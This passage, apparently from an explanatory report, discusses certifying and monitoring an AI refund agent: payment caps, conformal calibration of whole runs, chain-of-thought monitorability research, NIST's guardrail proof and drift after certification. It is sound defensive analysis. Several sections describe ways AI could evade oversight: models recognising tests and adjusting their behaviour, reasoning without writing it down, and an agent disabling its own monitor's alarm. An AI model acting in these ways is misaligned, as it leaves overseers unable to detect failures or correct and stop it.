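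The shop must also decide before testing whether mistakes along the way count as failures. The agent might open another customer's record, correct itself and still make the right refund decision, but it has then read private data it had no reason to see. If the shop measures separate failure rates for refund decisions and privacy, it doesn't have to call the whole case a success or a failure.

### What the shop can certify

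| Claim | Evidence | Can the shop certify it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never pays more than £100 on one order | Review and tests of the payment software | Yes, whatever the model does, if it has no other way to pay |
| The agent decides at most 0.72% of ordinary refund requests wrongly | 2,000 random cases | Yes, for this version, policy and mix of customers |
| The agent resists people who search for a message that wins an undeserved refund | Attempts by specialist testers | Only that it resisted those attempts |
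| The agent is safe for any request | No defined set of cases to sample | No |

The payment limit supports the strongest claim, and it requires no statistics about the model. If the payment software also stops automatic refunds at £5,000 a day, wrong refunds cannot cost the shop more than that per day, however badly the agent performs. But neither limit helps customers whose valid refund requests the agent refuses.

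The 0.72% applies only to customers like those in the sample, so it doesn't cover someone who keeps rewording a false claim until it succeeds. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, a person making 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and could then try the successful wording again.

### Calibrating whole runs with ToolChain-CRC

A monitor for the refund agent must separate cases that may proceed from those that need human review. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) sets the threshold between the two with conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction that limits an average loss. It treats each complete run as one case, so the steps within a run may depend on each other in any way.

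1. Give each step a score from 0 to 1 while the agent works, with higher scores for less trustworthy steps. A retrieval step might score high if the document doesn't support the answer.
2. Combine the step scores into a run score, 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)…, which is high if any step looks bad.
3. Collect n past runs, score them in the same way, and have auditors label which ones failed.
4. Choose the highest threshold for which (1 + number of accepted failures) / (n + 1) ≤ α. An accepted failure is a failed run whose score is at or below the threshold.
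5. Accept new runs that score at or below the threshold. For others, have the agent retrieve again, use a safer tool, decline to answer or pass the case to a person.

With 999 calibration runs and a target α of 1%, the chosen threshold is the highest that lets through at most nine failures.

The combined score tends to penalise long runs. Three steps with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05 give 0.32, while 20 steps that each score only 0.05 give 0.64. Opoku and Banahene offer a weighted average as an alternative.

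They score the whole run because a good-looking answer can hide an earlier mistake:

accepted failures = those visible in the answer + those hidden in earlier steps

If 1% of all cases are accepted with a visibly wrong answer and another 3% are accepted with a plausible reply based on the wrong order, then 4% are wrongly accepted. A monitor calibrated only on final answers would control just the 1% with visibly wrong answers.

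The guarantee limits the share of all runs that are both accepted and failed. Someone relying on an accepted answer needs to know the failure rate among accepted runs, which the guarantee does not limit. A monitor that accepts 10% of runs could meet an 8% target even if most of those runs failed.

Opoku and Banahene tested the method on streams of tasks in which retrieval and tools became less reliable partway through. The table shows accepted failures after the change, as a share of all runs, against a target of 8%. SQuAD is a public collection of questions about short passages.

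| Experiment | Calibrated on final answer | Calibrated on whole run, no adjustment for change | ToolChain-CRC | Runs in which ToolChain-CRC intervened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated chain of tools | 10.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 67.7% (whole stream) |
| Retrieval of SQuAD passages | 31.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 68.6% |
| Answering SQuAD questions, with a check for support | 12.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 58.1% |
| Working agent with retrieval and a counting tool | 35.5% | 22.9% | 5.5% | 86.4% |

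Calibrating on the final answer missed the target in every experiment. Calibrating on the whole run was enough to meet it in the first three. In the last and most realistic experiment, only the full method met the target, and it accepted only 13.6% of runs. Accepted failures made up 5.5% of all runs, so about 40% of accepted runs had failed. The conditions were severe, since retrieval failed in 91% of tasks, but a shop could hardly use answers that are wrong this often. The experiments also used no commercial language model or real customer traffic, so they test the calibration method rather than a deployed agent.

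The method includes a running alarm that lets the system stop a run before the final answer. The alarm is an e-process, and for a false-alarm limit of 5% it goes off when the evidence reaches 20. If acceptable operation allows an 8% chance of failure at each step, one failed step can multiply the evidence by at most 1/0.08 = 12.5, so at least two steps must fail before the alarm goes off. The refund agent may already have paid by then, so the payment needs its own check beforehand. The alarm is better suited to stopping a long run or detecting trouble across many cases.

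The alarm also uses each step's realised risk, which auditors often establish only later. If the system uses its own running scores instead, the false-alarm guarantee depends on how those scores behave when the agent is performing acceptably.

### Changing tools and documents

Exchangeability fails when the shop replaces its search tool or rewrites its returns policy. ToolChain-CRC then gives more weight to past runs that resemble current ones and reports the effective sample size:

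(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If only 50 of 1,000 calibration runs resemble the new cases and they share all the weight equally, the effective sample size is 50. The guarantee weakens from α to

α + L × (distance between the weighted old runs and the new ones)

where L limits how quickly the risk can change with distance. The developer has to estimate both the distance and L, so this is no longer a guarantee from exchangeability alone.

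In one experiment, the estimated margin for drift and small samples was typically 67.5 percentage points after the change, more than eight times the target of 8%. Accepted failures stayed at 0.3% of runs only because the system intervened in 97.7% of runs. Opoku and Banahene treat a large margin as a warning to collect new calibration runs or refer more cases to people, which seems right.

Like other substitutes for labels, the distance can miss a change that alters only which decisions are correct, such as a cut in the return period from 30 days to 14. The shop should therefore treat a new policy as a version change and retest the affected cases, even if the drift score stays low.

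### What makes an agent's conduct observable

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended, using evidence that includes its actions and outputs. The institute's earlier summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, lists four sources of evidence. The refund agent illustrates how each could weaken.

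| Evidence | In the refund agent | How it could weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Orders opened, payments made | A harmful action looks like a normal one |
| Reasoning text, or chain of thought | "No photo, but approve anyway" | The model reasons without writing its steps down |
| Internal activations | Patterns in the network's calculations | People can no longer interpret them |
| Messages between agents | A request to a separate fraud-checking agent | The agents stop using language that people can follow |

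According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically monitor one advanced agent by having another review its actions and reasoning text. The reasoning can reveal problems that aren't visible in the actions. For example, a £60 refund looks ordinary in the payment records, but the reasoning may show that the agent ignored a missing photo. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a machine-learning conference paper, found that monitors that read the reasoning outperformed those that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor.

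Reasoning text may become less useful for monitoring, however. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two warning signs, a model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down and its ability to control what it writes in that reasoning. Better base models and some architecture changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase the second. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

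In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used UK AISI's tests of unreleased models to track properties that support monitoring. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. UK AISI still considers existing techniques largely effective for today's systems, but warns that developers don't routinely track many of the properties those techniques depend on, so the loss of one could go unnoticed.

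A monitor's miss rate is therefore valid only for the model version on which the developer measured it, even if the monitor stays the same. The shop could measure the rate twice, with and without the reasoning text. Suppose the monitor misses 20% of the agent's failures when it reads the reasoning and 50% when it sees only actions. With the agent's failure rate at its bound of 0.72%, undetected failures would make up 0.14% of cases with the reasoning and 0.36% without it. If the shop can tolerate 0.36%, its certificate does not require the reasoning to stay informative.

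### NIST's argument for continuous updating

In June 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev. NIST concludes that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt (an input designed to make a system break its rules), and it presented the proof as support for moving from one-off security to continuous monitoring and updating.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, models guardrails as a checker that accepts a statement only with a proof it can verify. The main theorem is that every such checker has a true statement about forbidden prompts that it cannot verify. The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem:

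1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding harmless text to one produces another.
2. Only finitely many programs are at most n bits long, and each outputs at most one prompt. For infinitely many forbidden prompts, it is therefore true that every program that outputs them is longer than n bits.
3. Now write a program that searches through prompts and proofs until the checker verifies this statement for some prompt, and then outputs that prompt. The program's length grows only with log₂ n, so for large n it is shorter than n bits.
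4. If the search succeeded, a short program would have output a prompt that no short program can output. The checker can therefore never verify the statement for any prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

This version assumes unlimited computing power and prompts of unlimited length. A second version covers real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. It assumes that possible adversarial prompts vastly outnumber the rules against them. Its proof is less convincing because, in one of its two cases, the statement that the checker fails to verify is false, so the failure reveals no weakness in the checker.

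NIST's conclusion also doesn't follow directly from the theorem. The unverifiable statement is about the length of programs, while a guardrail only has to decide whether to block a prompt. A guardrail that blocked every prompt would stop every attack, though it would make the system useless. The conclusion is still plausible for systems that have to answer people. The research Vassilev cites, in which prompt-based attacks on language-model agents succeeded almost every time, is probably stronger evidence for it than the theorem.

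The proof doesn't show which prompts would defeat a particular product, how long an attacker would need to find one, or whether one product is safer than another. It also gives the shop no reason to doubt its payment limit, because the payment software compares two numbers rather than interpreting a message.

NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating guardrails in response, and preparing to limit damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make a successful attack too expensive for attackers. The shop's daily cap helps by limiting how much they can earn from an attack.

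But a certificate covers one frozen version, and updates are frequent. The shop could agree on a change plan in advance, like those the FDA accepts for medical devices. A guardrail update could then go live at once if it only blocks more requests, since a person can handle the blocked ones. An update that gives the agent more freedom would first have to pass a new test.

### When behaviour can change after certification

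Singh proves that tests which end at certification cannot bound later failures if the system's behaviour can change afterwards. A routine model update by the provider can cause such a change. UK AISI also reports that advanced models are increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, so good test results may not carry over to normal use.

The number of extra failures depends on how long the agent runs before someone checks it again:

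extra failures = number of cases before the agent is stopped × increase in failure rate

Suppose the shop handles 500 refund cases a day and the agent's failure rate rises from 0.4% to 5%. A check after 30 days would come after about 690 extra failures. If the shop instead reviewed 25 random cases a day and ran an e-process against its 0.72% bound, with an alarm when the e-process reaches 100, it would detect the rise after about 84 reviewed cases. That would take just over three days, with about 77 extra failures in that time.

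This benefit depends on someone having the power to stop the agent when the alarm goes off. In one of Singh's experiments, continued monitoring with permanent revocation cut violations from 12.0 to 3.8 per 24 assigned tasks. The system also carried out fewer tasks, so the shop would need staff ready to take over. Reviewers should choose real cases at random after the agent has finished them, so that the agent cannot predict which ones they will check.

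An agent that can change its own monitor can disable the alarm. The operator should therefore keep the monitor, its threshold and its logs on systems the agent cannot write to. Someone outside the team that benefits from keeping the agent running should have the power to revoke its approval.

### Narrow certificates or a broader judgment

One response to these difficulties is to certify narrow uses one at a time, in line with Bakirtzis and colleagues' list of permitted pairs of use and context. The refund agent suits this approach because it handles a stream of similar cases with a limited set of tools, and people can recognise most of its failures. An outsider can repeat the test and compare the result with a limit set in advance.

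Certifying a general-purpose model separately for each use takes a lot of testing. To show a failure rate below 1% in each of 100 uses, a developer would need at least 29,900 labelled cases, even if none failed. A new model version would put all 100 certificates in doubt. Separate certificates also may not cover what happens when uses combine, for instance when an agent that may read customer records also gains permission to send email.

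The alternative is to treat the statistics as one input to a broader judgment about safety. OpenAI describes monitorability as a core pillar of its safety cases, which are assurance cases for its models. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside a developer and test claims about its monitors, including that they cover every internal deployment, would detect an agent operating without authorisation, and are themselves trustworthy. A failure rate can support the detection claim, but the coverage claim requires an inventory of where agents run.

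A broader judgment can account for severe failures that are too rare to count in tests, but it has no natural pass mark, and a developer under commercial pressure may always find a reason to continue. The methods are also unsettled. NIST's *New Report*, a March 2026 summary of practitioner workshops and published research, lists a lack of trusted guidelines for monitoring. It leaves open how often to monitor, whether to tailor monitoring to each use, and how monitoring relates to auditing.

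Much of this disagreement is about whether developers can prevent harm by monitoring and blocking an agent's actions, without strong evidence about the model itself. The experts UK AISI interviewed were divided. This approach seems largely workable for refunds, because a few checks cover every way of paying out money. An agent that writes and runs code across a company's systems can cause harm in far more ways, so narrow certificates are unlikely to cover them all.

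Even then, the developer can commit to some numerical limits in advance. It could stage 60 incidents of kinds that the monitor's designers have not seen, and withhold approval if the monitor misses any. If the monitor caught all 60, the developer could say with 95% confidence that it misses at most 4.9% of incidents like the staged ones.
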